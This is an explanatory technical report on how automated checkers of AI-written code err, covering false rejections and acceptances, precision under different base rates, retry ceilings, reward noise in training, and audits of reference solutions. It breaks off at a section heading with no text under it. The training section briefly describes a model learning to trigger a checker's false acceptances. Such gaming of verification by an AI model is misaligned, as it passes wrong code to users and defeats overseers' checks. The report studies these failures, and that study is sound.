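# Testing automated checkers of AI-generated code against reference solutions

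## What a code checker does and the two ways it errs

A code checker, or verifier, is an automatic procedure that takes a program and returns a verdict or score on whether it is correct. Programmers have used such procedures, mostly tests, for decades. They matter more now that language models write code, because a model can write attempts at a task faster than anyone can read them, and a checker often decides which attempts to keep. Each attempt, called a candidate, is either a whole program or a patch, which is a set of changes to an existing program. A verifier is called a filter when someone uses it to discard the candidates it rejects.

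The checker is software or another model, and it can err by rejecting a correct candidate or accepting an incorrect one. Measuring how often each error happens requires candidates that someone has judged correct or incorrect without using the checker.

### One small task, from prompt to verdict

Suppose the prompt reads: "Write a Python function `distinct` that returns the distinct items of a list of numbers." A model answers with this candidate:

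```python
def distinct(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

Turning the list into a set drops the duplicates, and `sorted` makes a list of what remains. On a second try the model writes something longer:

```python
def distinct(items):
    result = [items[0]]
    for x in items[1:]:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

This version starts from the first item and adds each later one that is not yet in the result. An empty list has no first item, so the function crashes on it. The prompt does not exclude empty lists, so the second candidate is wrong and the first is right.

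Now let the checker consist of a single test:

```python
assert distinct([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]
```

The first candidate returns `[1, 2, 3]` and fails. The second returns `[3, 1, 2]` and passes. The checker has got both wrong, for unrelated reasons. It demands the order of first appearance, which the prompt never mentioned, and that makes it an overspecified test: one that demands a detail the task never stated, so that some correct solutions fail. It also never tries an empty list. The expected value `[3, 1, 2]` had to come from somewhere, perhaps from the test author's own solution, which happened to preserve order. Whatever supplies the expected result of a test is its oracle. Two better tests reverse both verdicts:

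```python
assert sorted(distinct([3, 1, 3, 2])) == [1, 2, 3]
assert distinct([]) == []
```

HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, includes a similar task. Problem 58 asks for the sorted unique elements that two lists share. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution that sorts the elements and then converts them to a set, which does not preserve the order. The program passed the benchmark's original tests because its output happened to be sorted on those inputs, but it failed when `[6, 8, 1]` was given as both lists. Testing the order is fair here because the task asks for sorted output. Whether a test is overspecified therefore depends on the specification, the statement in words or logic of what the program must do. Liu and colleagues also found that many benchmark descriptions are too vague to settle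 such questions, for instance about which inputs are allowed.

### Four kinds of checker

Tests run the candidate on chosen inputs and compare its output with what the oracle expects. A model judge is a language model that reads the task and the candidate and gives an opinion. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models answered YES or NO on whether short Python and Java programs met their requirements. A security scanner matches the code against patterns of known vulnerabilities without running it. Scanners are fast and repeatable, but a missing check often leaves no pattern to match (*SPLASH*, 2026). A proof checker, such as Lean, verifies a mathematical proof that the program meets a formal specification.

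The last kind is nearly immune to error within its limits, but Gupta and Joshi (2026) stress in *Checking the Checkers* that Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may fail to capture the intended problem. If the specification of `distinct` required only that no number appear twice in the output, a function that always returned an empty list could be proved to meet it. From the 58 studies they survey, they conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to.

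Some verifiers return a score instead of a verdict, and the user picks a threshold. A score is calibrated if it can also serve as a probability, and calibration matters most for model judges.

### Verdict against truth

Set the checker's verdict against the truth and there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, for 100 candidates:

| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is wrong | Total |
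|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 54 | 10 (false acceptances) | 64 |
| Checker rejects | 6 (false rejections) | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Five quantities follow, and they differ mainly in what one divides by.

- The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier rejects: 6 of 60, or 10%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts: 10 of 40, or 25%.
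- The base rate is the share of candidates that are correct before any filtering: 60%.
- The survival share is the share of all candidates that the filter lets through: 64%.
- The precision of the survivors is the share of accepted candidates that are correct: 54 of 64, or about 84%.

Precision and survival share both change with the base rate, which depends on the pool of candidates and not on the checker. Researchers can therefore change the base rate greatly by choosing a different pool, as studies of automated program repair show, where tools generate patches for known bugs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation*, assembled 2,274 patches, about half of them correct, but 965 were the developers' own fixes, added to balance the set. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, cite a collection of 1,988 patches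 from one repair tool, all of which passed their tests but only 83 of which (4%) were correct. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, object to artificially balanced sets because they can measure how well a checker classifies patches, but not whether it would help a developer facing the patches that tools really produce.

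The table has no cell for a checker that returns no verdict, and studies handle that case differently. Farrag computes each rate only over programs that received a verdict. A study that counted every missing verdict as a rejection would report more false rejections from the same run.

### The same quantities under other names

Papers rarely use the same terms for these rates, and "positive" causes the most confusion. Two March 2026 papers on the same problem use it in opposite ways. Williams and colleagues call a correct patch positive, so their false positive is a wrong patch that the checker accepted. Zhang and colleagues call a wrong patch positive, because they want to catch wrong patches, so their false positive is a correct patch that the checker rejected. They report a recall of 87% for one of their best models, which means it caught 87% of the wrong patches and had a false acceptance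 rate of 13%. A reader used to the other convention would take the same figure to mean a false rejection rate of 13%.

Security research follows the second convention. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), a false positive is harmless code that a scanner flagged. Precision, the share of flags that a human expert confirmed, was 82% for the scanner CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep. It covers only flagged code, so it doesn't show how much of the unflagged code is safe.

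Studies of test suites mostly agree on what to measure, but they use different terms for it. *AetherCode* (2025), *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) and *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), for example, all treat a suite as a way to separate correct programs from wrong ones.

| Source | Share of correct candidates accepted (1 − false rejection rate) | Share of wrong candidates rejected (1 − false acceptance rate) | Meaning of "precision" |
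|---|---|---|---|
| *AetherCode* | true positive rate | true negative rate | – |
| *HARDTESTGEN* | recall | – | correct share of the accepted |
| *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* | fidelity | kill rate | – |
| Williams and colleagues | positive recall | negative recall | correct share of the accepted |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | recall | wrong share of the rejected |
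| Gupta and Joshi | 1 − false negative rate | 1 − false positive rate | – |

Program repair researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests and "overfitting" if it passes them but is wrong, which makes it a false acceptance by those tests. From here on, this report uses "false rejection" and "false acceptance" for the two errors, even where a study used other terms, and "precision" means the precision of the survivors unless stated otherwise.

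### What stands in for the truth

The columns of the two-by-two table assume we know which candidates are correct. In practice, that knowledge comes from a reference check, a more trusted judgement that we compare with the verifier's verdicts. The check may be a much larger test suite or a panel of programmers. It often involves a reference solution, a program or patch that people accept as correct for the task, usually because a human developer wrote it. A reference patch is commonly called a gold patch. Wu and colleagues insist on separating the oracle the verifier uses to reach its verdict from the oracle that labels the verdict right or wrong. If the same tests served as both, the measured error would be zero by construction.

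The crudest reference check would compare the candidate's text with the reference solution's. It fails because very different code can do the same thing, which is also why Liu and colleagues dismiss text-similarity scores for judging programs. In *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) measured how often correct patches differ from the developer's. They collected patches that ten repair tools had produced for Defects4J, a benchmark of real bugs in Java projects. The tools' makers had labelled all of these patches correct. The researchers dropped two that an earlier study had shown to be wrong, then had 27 students judge nearly all the rest, three to a patch, and removed six more. Of the 177 correct patches left, 132 were identical to the developer's and 45, or 25.4%, differed in syntax. In 33 of the 45, the tool edited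 the same place in a different way. For one bug, the developer deleted an `if` block, while the tool changed the block's condition to one that could never hold. Another patch made its change 430 lines away from the developer's.

These tools predate language models. The annotators looked for patches equivalent to the developer's, so the sample probably leaves out acceptable repairs that behave differently. The nearest figure for a language model is in *SWE-Bench+* (2024). Of 251 GPT-4 patches that passed all their tests, 76 (30%) were different fixes from the gold patch, and the study did not attribute this category to weak tests.

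A sound reference check therefore runs the candidate and the reference on the same inputs and compares their behaviour. A difference doesn't by itself show that the candidate is wrong, so someone has to consult the specification to decide. If the reference solution for `distinct` keeps the order of first appearance, for example, the sorted candidate differs from it on almost any unsorted list but is still correct. Wu and colleagues make the same point about gold patches, whose incidental choices may have nothing to do with the bug.

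The reference can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi put the share of faulty reference solutions in HumanEval at 11%. An audit in *CodeAssay* (2026) found seven references that failed or contradicted their own tests, and five with a security flaw that the auditor could reproduce. Using several references does not remove this risk. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes one problem on which a panel of eight reference programs was the outlier when compared with a pool of 200 submissions, and the auditors withdrew 123 findings.

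Such mistakes distort the measured rates in a predictable direction. Suppose a fraction *e* of the programs labelled correct are in fact wrong, and the checker treats them like any other wrong program. Then

measured false rejection rate = (1 − *e*) × true false rejection rate + *e* × (1 − false acceptance rate).

With *e* at 10%, a true false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 2%, the measured false rejection rate is 14.3%. Most of these measured false rejections are buggy solutions that were wrongly labeled correct and that the checker was right to reject. The more bugs a checker catches, the more these bad labels inflate its measured false rejection rate.

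Farrag found a similar problem in the Mostly Basic Programming Problems, another set of short Python tasks. The released test code defined its assertions but never called them, so it could not have caught a wrong answer. Under the original scoring, model judges that had to explain and fix what they rejected turned down 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. With labels that Farrag had checked against the written requirements, the figure was 5.9%. The two scorings differ in more than their labels, so bad labels may not explain the whole gap. A high rejection rate among supposedly correct solutions can mean that the labels are wrong, as *CodeHacker* (2026) infers, or that a test is overspecified. Determining which requires inspecting the rejected programs.

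Measuring the false acceptance rate requires programs known to be wrong. These can be real failed submissions or mutants. Mutants are programs made wrong on purpose, usually by a small change to a correct one, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. A test suite "kills" a mutant when at least one test fails on it.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence on checkers of AI-written code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. For each one, they ran the tests twice, first with only the new tests added and then with the rest of the pull request in place. They dropped tasks in which no test went from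 failing to passing, as well as tasks with installation or runtime errors, which left 2,294.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests that will grade it. The grader applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes under their labels in the benchmark:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in. They check that the patch solves the issue. Every task has at least one, and 40% have two or more.
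- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else. The median task has 51 tests guarding existing behaviour.

A patch counts as resolving the issue only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), which uses the official grading service, notes that a half-finished repair, a repair that breaks something else and an attempt with no valid patch all count equally as failures.

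Here, the gold patch is the developers' code change, and the verifier is the repository's tests. Jimenez and colleagues intended to allow solutions that differ from the gold patch, but the developers wrote the tests to accompany their own fix. The gold patch passes the FAIL_TO_PASS tests by construction, so running it cannot show whether another correct patch would fail them.

OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument. The developers decided to deprecate the argument, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion the model isn't given. A patch would fail this test if it made the argument work or if it deprecated the argument with a differently worded warning.

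## What the error rates imply for a filter's output

People who filter AI-written code want to know how much of what passes is correct. This fraction, the filter's precision, depends on both the checker's two error rates and the base rate, which is the fraction of code that was correct before filtering.

### From error rates to precision

Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate. A share *p* of the candidates is correct, and the checker accepts 1 − *r* of these. The other 1 − *p* are wrong, and it accepts *a* of these. The survival share *s* is the sum:

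*s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Only the first term counts correct programs, so

precision of the survivors = *p*(1 − *r*) / *s*

Epidemiologists use the same two formulas for medical tests and call precision "positive predictive value" (*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives both formulas).

Now take a checker with *r* = 10% and *a* = 20%, and give it two pools of 1,000 candidates.

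| | Base rate 60% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 540 | 90 |
| Wrong and accepted | 80 | 180 |
| Survivors | 620 | 270 |
| Precision of the survivors | 87% | 33% |
| Correct but rejected | 60 | 10 |
| All rejected | 380 | 730 |

Both columns use the same checker. In the second column, most of the programs that pass are wrong, because the checker accepts 180 of the 900 wrong programs (20%) and 90 of the 100 correct ones (90%).

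A survival share alone, even a low one, does not show how good a filter's output is. The lower share, 27%, could also come from a third pool with a base rate of 30% and a checker that also rejects 10% of correct programs but never accepts a wrong one. That checker passes 90% of the 30%, or 27% of the pool, and every survivor is correct. A filter that kept 27% of the candidates at random would have the same survival share, but its output would be no better than its input.

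Before filtering, a pool has *p*/(1 − *p*) correct candidates for each wrong one. The filter multiplies that ratio by (1 − *r*)/*a*, which is 4.5 for this checker. The first pool goes from 1.5 correct programs per wrong one to 6.75, and the second goes from one correct program for every nine wrong ones to one for every two. False acceptances usually affect precision far more than false rejections do. In the second pool, eliminating false rejections entirely would raise precision from 33% to 36%, while halving the false acceptance rate would raise it to 50%. False rejections mainly discard correct programs that someone has already paid to generate.

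The multiplier exceeds 1 only if 1 − *r* is greater than *a*, that is, if the checker accepts correct programs more often than wrong ones. The difference, 1 − *r* − *a*, is called Youden's index, or *J*. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recount that Rogan and Gladen, writing about disease screening in 1978, would not call a procedure a "test" unless *J* was positive.

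### Checkers whose rejections are more reliable than their acceptances

Many code checkers look only for failures. A program that fails a fair test is wrong, but one that passes may still have errors the test doesn't check for. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call such checkers one-sided. They measured the asymmetry on three sets of programming problems, using each problem's public tests to check programs written by two small Qwen3 models. They treat every rejection as correct by construction, which holds as long as no public test is overspecified. Between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed were wrong.

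The wide range comes mostly from the base rate. For the smaller model, the public tests had similar false acceptance rates on the CodeContests and TACO problems, at 9% and 12%. Yet 21% of the programs that passed were wrong on CodeContests and 65% on TACO, mainly because the TACO problems were harder for the model. Solving the precision formula for *p* gives base rates of about 25% for CodeContests and 6% for TACO.

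Reliable rejections don't guarantee a useful filter either. Xu and colleagues also asked the models to look for errors in solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. When the smaller model reported an error, it was right 96% of the time, but it caught only 12.5% of the wrong solutions. Those figures imply that filtering raised the share of correct solutions from about 50% to about 54%.

A low base rate can also make an ordinary checker seem reliable when it rejects code and unreliable when it accepts it. In the 10% pool above, 720 of the 730 rejected candidates are wrong, so nearly 99% of rejections are justified, but two thirds of the accepted candidates are also wrong. Someone who saw only this pool might trust the checker's rejections too much, because it still rejects one correct program in ten, and in the 60% pool only 84% of its rejections are justified.

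### Working back from the survival share

Often *s* is the only quantity that costs nothing to observe. If *r* and *a* are known from elsewhere, the first formula can be solved for the base rate:

*p* = (*s* − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction. For the two pools above, it correctly gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 60% and (0.27 − 0.20)/0.70 = 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, where people commonly report the raw share of accepted answers as the accuracy. The raw share is too high when the true accuracy is below *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is two thirds for this checker, and too low when it is above. A model that is right 10% of the time would appear to score 27%, and one that is right 90% of the time would appear to score 83%, so the raw scores also understate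 the gap between them.

The correction fails completely when *r* + *a* = 1. The checker then accepts correct and wrong programs equally often, *s* equals *a* whatever the base rate, and the denominator is zero. Close to that point the formula still returns a number, but a poor one. Suppose someone estimated *r* from *c* correct programs and *a* from *w* wrong ones, and the pool has *n* candidates. The variance of the corrected estimate is then approximately

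[ *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*w* + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*c* ] / (1 − *r* − *a*)²

The squared term in the denominator makes the estimate imprecise. Even with a fairly good *J* of 0.7, a very large pool and 100 labelled programs of each kind, the 95% interval around a true base rate of 10% runs from about zero to about 20%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from *a*, so labelling more wrong programs would narrow the interval most. Lee and colleagues automate this choice by labelling a small pilot set, then dividing the remaining effort according to which error rate contributes more uncertainty.

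Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, because the estimate of the test's false positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

The formula can also return an impossible answer. If this checker let through 15% of a pool, the estimated base rate would be −7%. An estimate slightly outside the range of 0% to 100% may be due to chance, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. An estimate far outside the range means that *r* or *a* is wrong for this pool.

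That last problem is the most serious in practice, because it usually produces a believable number. Error rates measured on one model's programs may not hold for another's. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, with the original tests as the checker and a much larger test suite as the truth. The false acceptance rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were subtler. Using Vicuna-7B's rate to correct GPT-4o's score would barely change it.

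Comparisons between models are even more fragile. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested judges on multiple-choice biology questions. One judge had a *J* of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models found a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, which uses some of the labelling effort that sharing would have saved.

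### Why reading the rejects does not give the false rejection rate

A team that worries about losing good code will often read a sample of the candidates the filter rejected. In the 60% pool, such an audit would find that 60 of the 380 rejected candidates are correct, or 16%. The false rejection rate is 10%, because it divides the same 60 by all 600 correct candidates. In the 10% pool, the audit would find that 10 of the 730 rejected candidates are correct, or 1.4%, and the false rejection rate is still 10%. The audit is useful for measuring how much of the rejected code is good, but its result changes with the base rate.

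Getting *r* requires an audit of the accepted candidates as well, and then the full counts:

*r* = (rejected × correct share of the rejected) / (rejected × correct share of the rejected + accepted × correct share of the accepted)

Estimating the share of cases caught from a reviewed sample can give a badly wrong answer if the full counts of flagged and cleared items are ignored. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* with an algorithm that searches medical records for a disease. It flags 100 patients and clears 1,000. Reviewers read 50 charts from each group and find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the cleared ones. Pooling the charts suggests that the algorithm catches 49 of 52 cases, or 94%. Scaled up to the full groups, however, those rates imply about 98 cases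 among the flagged patients and 60 among the cleared ones, so the algorithm catches about 98 of 158, or 62%.

Even the corrected figure is unreliable when the audit of the rejects finds few errors. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors scan 500 patients for cancer and later biopsy 40 of the 400 whose scans looked normal. The corrected estimate of the share of cancers the scan catches is 77% if two of the 40 have cancer, 87% if one does and 100% if none does. The same problem arises in the 10% pool above, where an audit of 50 rejected candidates would find fewer than one correct program on average. The estimated false rejection rate would be 0% if the audit found none, 14% if it found one and 24% if it found two.

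### How many correct programs are enough

The more direct method is to collect programs already known to be correct, run the checker on all of them and count the rejections. A clean result then invites the question of how much it proves. If the true false rejection rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent correct programs all pass is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

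If a checker rejects none of 100 correct programs, its false rejection rate could still be up to 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct programs with no rejections. If the checker rejected none of the 164 HumanEval reference solutions, the bound would be 1.8%. The same calculation bounds the false acceptance rate when the checker accepts none of the wrong programs it is tested on.

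Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. With code, the equivalent question is whether the correct programs were varied enough to reveal wrongful rejections. Reference solutions written by the test's author are as uninformative here as gold patches.

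The word "independent" matters too. It's cheap to collect many correct programs by asking a model for several solutions to each task, but one overspecified test can reject all the solutions to its task together. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this kind of clustering for rule-based checkers of mathematics answers. Across 24,998 problems with eight answers each, the correlation between checker errors on the same problem was 0.53. The usual formula for the effective size of a group of *k* with correlation ρ is

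*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

and eight answers with a correlation of 0.53 are worth 8/4.71, or about 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may come from some problems being harder than others, which Xin didn't separate out, and nobody should assume that code has the same figure. As an illustration, though, suppose a checker accepts all of 320 correct programs, eight for each of 40 tasks. Treating them as independent gives a bound of 0.9%. With Xin's correlation they are worth about 68 programs, and the bound is roughly 4.4%. If errors always struck a whole task or none of it, only the 40 tasks would count, and the bound would be 7.5%.

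Adding tasks is therefore more useful than adding solutions per task. A study that already has several solutions per task can at least compute its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly resamples its 82 scientific papers, keeping all the comparisons from each paper together.

### Retrying until something passes

One way to use a filter is to keep generating attempts until one passes the checker. If the checker is perfect, this works whenever the model has any chance of success. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that there is a limit to how well this strategy works with an imperfect checker.

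The reason is that each new attempt at a task is a fresh draw. Ten rejections in a row don't make the eleventh program any more likely to be right. Whenever the first acceptance comes, the accepted program is correct with a probability equal to the precision, so extra attempts only raise the chance of having something to submit. Iyengar derives the exact formula for up to *N* attempts:

chance of submitting a correct program = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

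Apply it to a single task that a model solves 10% of the time, with the same checker as before.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | The submitted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| No limit | 100% | 33% |

After 20 attempts the model has almost certainly written a correct program, but the checker can't distinguish it from the wrong ones that also pass. With one attempt, the filter lowers the success rate, because it sometimes rejects a correct program and there is no other to use. Iyengar found a much larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench, where a language model that judged patches cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% with one attempt per issue. Such losses shrink with more attempts, except on tasks where the checker rejects every correct solution.

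Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval and a similar benchmark, using the original tests as the checker and extended tests to determine which programs were correct. Several weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. The comparisons are dated, since they involve models such as Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, but the ceiling applies to any model that sometimes writes wrong programs that the checker accepts.

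Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more "false positives", while Iyengar found that the rate rises with a model's strength and describes this as a replication. Both findings can hold because the two rates have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues compared the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar compared the share of wrong programs that were accepted. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If the tests reject no correct program, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, against 12% of the weak model's.

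Across many tasks, retrying can make the output worse. A model passes the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances come increasingly from hard tasks, where the base rate is low and more of the accepted programs are wrong. Whether to keep retrying depends on how much harm a bug does. If a correct program gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, submitting raises the expected score only when precision exceeds 80%. Precision in the first pool is 87%, which is above that threshold, while in the second it is 33% regardless of the number of attempts. Using the same scoring, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if generating code were free.

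Another remedy is to call the checker more than once, which works only if its mistakes vary from call to call. Iyengar took the majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen model judges on mathematics answers. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, but acceptance of wrong ones rose proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the multiplier (1 − *r*)/*a* fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls helped.

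If a checker returns scores, the user can also try to get past the ceiling by submitting the highest-scoring candidate instead of any that passes. The success rate then approaches the precision among top-scoring candidates, which may be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted ones. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the top-scoring candidate from one combined scoring system reached 86% to 93% on the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for acceptance by judges. On the science questions, it reached 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

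### Using verdicts as a training signal

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of attempts at one task, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training step makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the checker errs at random, a correct attempt earns 1 − *r* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. Subtracting the group's average removes whatever both kinds have in common and leaves only the gap between them:

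average reward of correct attempts − average reward of wrong attempts = 1 − *r* − *a*

The training signal is therefore multiplied by *J*, which also appears in the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen correction. For the checker with *r* = 10% and *a* = 20%, the signal keeps 70% of its strength. Gupta and Joshi note that this is exact when training only subtracts the average reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, also divides by the spread of the rewards in the group, which adds another factor.

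In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how *J* affects a whole training run. If *J* is positive, the model should still improve, but more slowly. If *J* is zero, the model should drift, and if *J* is negative, it should get worse. They trained a small model on Python tasks with artificially flipped rewards, and it switched between improving and getting worse where the theory predicts.

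All of this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the program is correct, but real checkers tend to repeat their mistakes on the same programs. The single test for `distinct` will always reject the correct sorted version and accept the version that crashes on an empty list. If the model writes only those two programs, then for this task *r* and *a* are both 100%, *J* is −1, and training makes the wrong program more likely. If the other nine tasks in a set of ten have perfect tests, and each task has an equal mix of correct and wrong attempts, the average error rates are both 10%. The formula then predicts a signal at 80% strength on every task, but the model actually gets a full-strength signal on nine tasks and is trained toward the wrong program on the tenth.

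If recurring false rejections lead the checker to reject every attempt at a task, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that task. Recurring false acceptances are more dangerous when a model can trigger them deliberately, because each success makes the trigger more common, which raises the false acceptance rate during training. In controlled experiments with such repeated errors, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that neither the overall error rate nor *J* reliably predicted how training would go. Xu and colleagues train only on rejections, making rejected attempts less likely without ever directly rewarding accepted ones. This keeps the model from learning wrong programs that pass, but only where the rejections are reliable.

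## Testing checkers on programs of known correctness

The calculations above assume that a checker's two error rates are known. Researchers have measured these rates on pools of programs ranging from one reference solution per task to millions of contest submissions.

### Running the reference solution through its own checker

The easiest of these tests is to submit each task's reference solution to the checker as if a model had written it. A rejection means something is wrong with the reference, the checker or the machine that runs them.

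*Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) ran this check on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks drawn from active software projects, a few days after the benchmark's release on May 26, 2026. Each task comes with a reference solution and a verifier, which adds hidden tests to the project and runs them. The check doesn't require running a model, so it took less than an hour on one rented machine and cost less than a dollar.

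On the first run, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim thought 113 separate defects were implausible and looked for a fault in something the tasks shared. DeepSWE uses a tool called Docker Compose to start each task in an isolated environment. Kim's machine didn't have the tool, so every task stopped before it reached the verifier. After Kim installed it, 109 reference solutions passed and four failed. Kim reran those four one at a time, in case running tasks in parallel had caused the failures, and they failed again. The cause is still unknown. The tasks could be broken, their tests could be unstable, or some software they depend on could have changed since the environment was built.

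The false start matters for anyone repeating the exercise, because a checker that cannot run looks the same in a results file as one that rejects everything. The 100% failure rate revealed the fault. A setup problem that affected only a few tasks, such as a missing library that four of them needed, would have produced results much like Kim's final ones.

A reference solution's failure can show that a task is broken, but a pass is much weaker evidence. As with gold patches, a solution that supplied a test's expected values is bound to pass that test, so the reference check can't show that the test is overspecified.

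Finding overspecified tests requires correct programs that other people wrote. By the previous section's calculation, five independent programs have a 97% chance of exposing a test that rejects half of all correct solutions. If the test rejects only one in ten, a 95% chance of exposing it requires 29 programs. The solution that supplied the expected values doesn't count toward either number.

### Tests that change their verdict

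A single run is also enough only if the checker would give the same answer again. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt each task up to 250 times in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which every fix changes a single file. In 11.3% of the tasks, the tests were flaky, meaning that they gave different results on the same candidate from one run to the next. Some of them occasionally rejected the gold patch.

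Running the reference solution once will miss many tests that fail intermittently. Even over ten runs, a test that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing every run.

Some instability comes from the candidate patch, so rerunning the gold patch will not reveal it. Two of the tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The gold patches sort the items and always pass. Some of the model's patches leave them unsorted and pass only when the items come out in the order the test expects. Whether such a patch is wrong depends on whether the issue asked for an order.

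Retrying makes this worse. Suppose a patch like this passes on one run in ten, and the model writes it in 20 of its 250 attempts. There is then an 88% chance that at least one passes and the task counts as solved. Brown and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis without the unstable tasks, so the effect on their overall score was small. The simplest protection is to run each rejected candidate several times and set aside any with mixed verdicts. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* reran each failing submission three times and dropped the ones that didn't fail consistently.

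### Solutions with a declared verdict

People who write problems for programming contests do the reference check more systematically. They keep several solutions with each problem, including bad ones, and record the expected outcome for each. Eolymp's *Reference solutions*, a help page from a contest platform, lists the outcomes an author can declare: passing every test, giving a wrong answer, crashing, or exceeding the time or memory limit. An author can also mark a borderline solution as "Timeout or Accepted".

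The platform then runs all of them and compares each verdict with the declaration. A slow solution declared "Timeout" passes this check if it times out. Any mismatch, in either direction, means something about the problem needs attention. The table shows how this would work for `distinct` if its only test were the one that expects `[3, 1, 2]` and the author also wanted solutions to be fast on long lists.

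| Stored solution | Declared outcome | What the single test does |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the order of first appearance | Correct | Accepts |
| Returns the items sorted | Correct | Rejects |
| Crashes on an empty list | Failure | Accepts |
| Compares every pair of items, so is slow on long lists | Timeout | Accepts |

The ordinary reference check, in the first row, reveals no defects. The other rows each reveal a different one: an overspecified expected value, a missing empty-list case and a missing long-list case.

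The method covers only the mistakes and alternative solutions that the author thought of. Submissions from real contestants supply the rest.

### Contest submissions as a labelled pool

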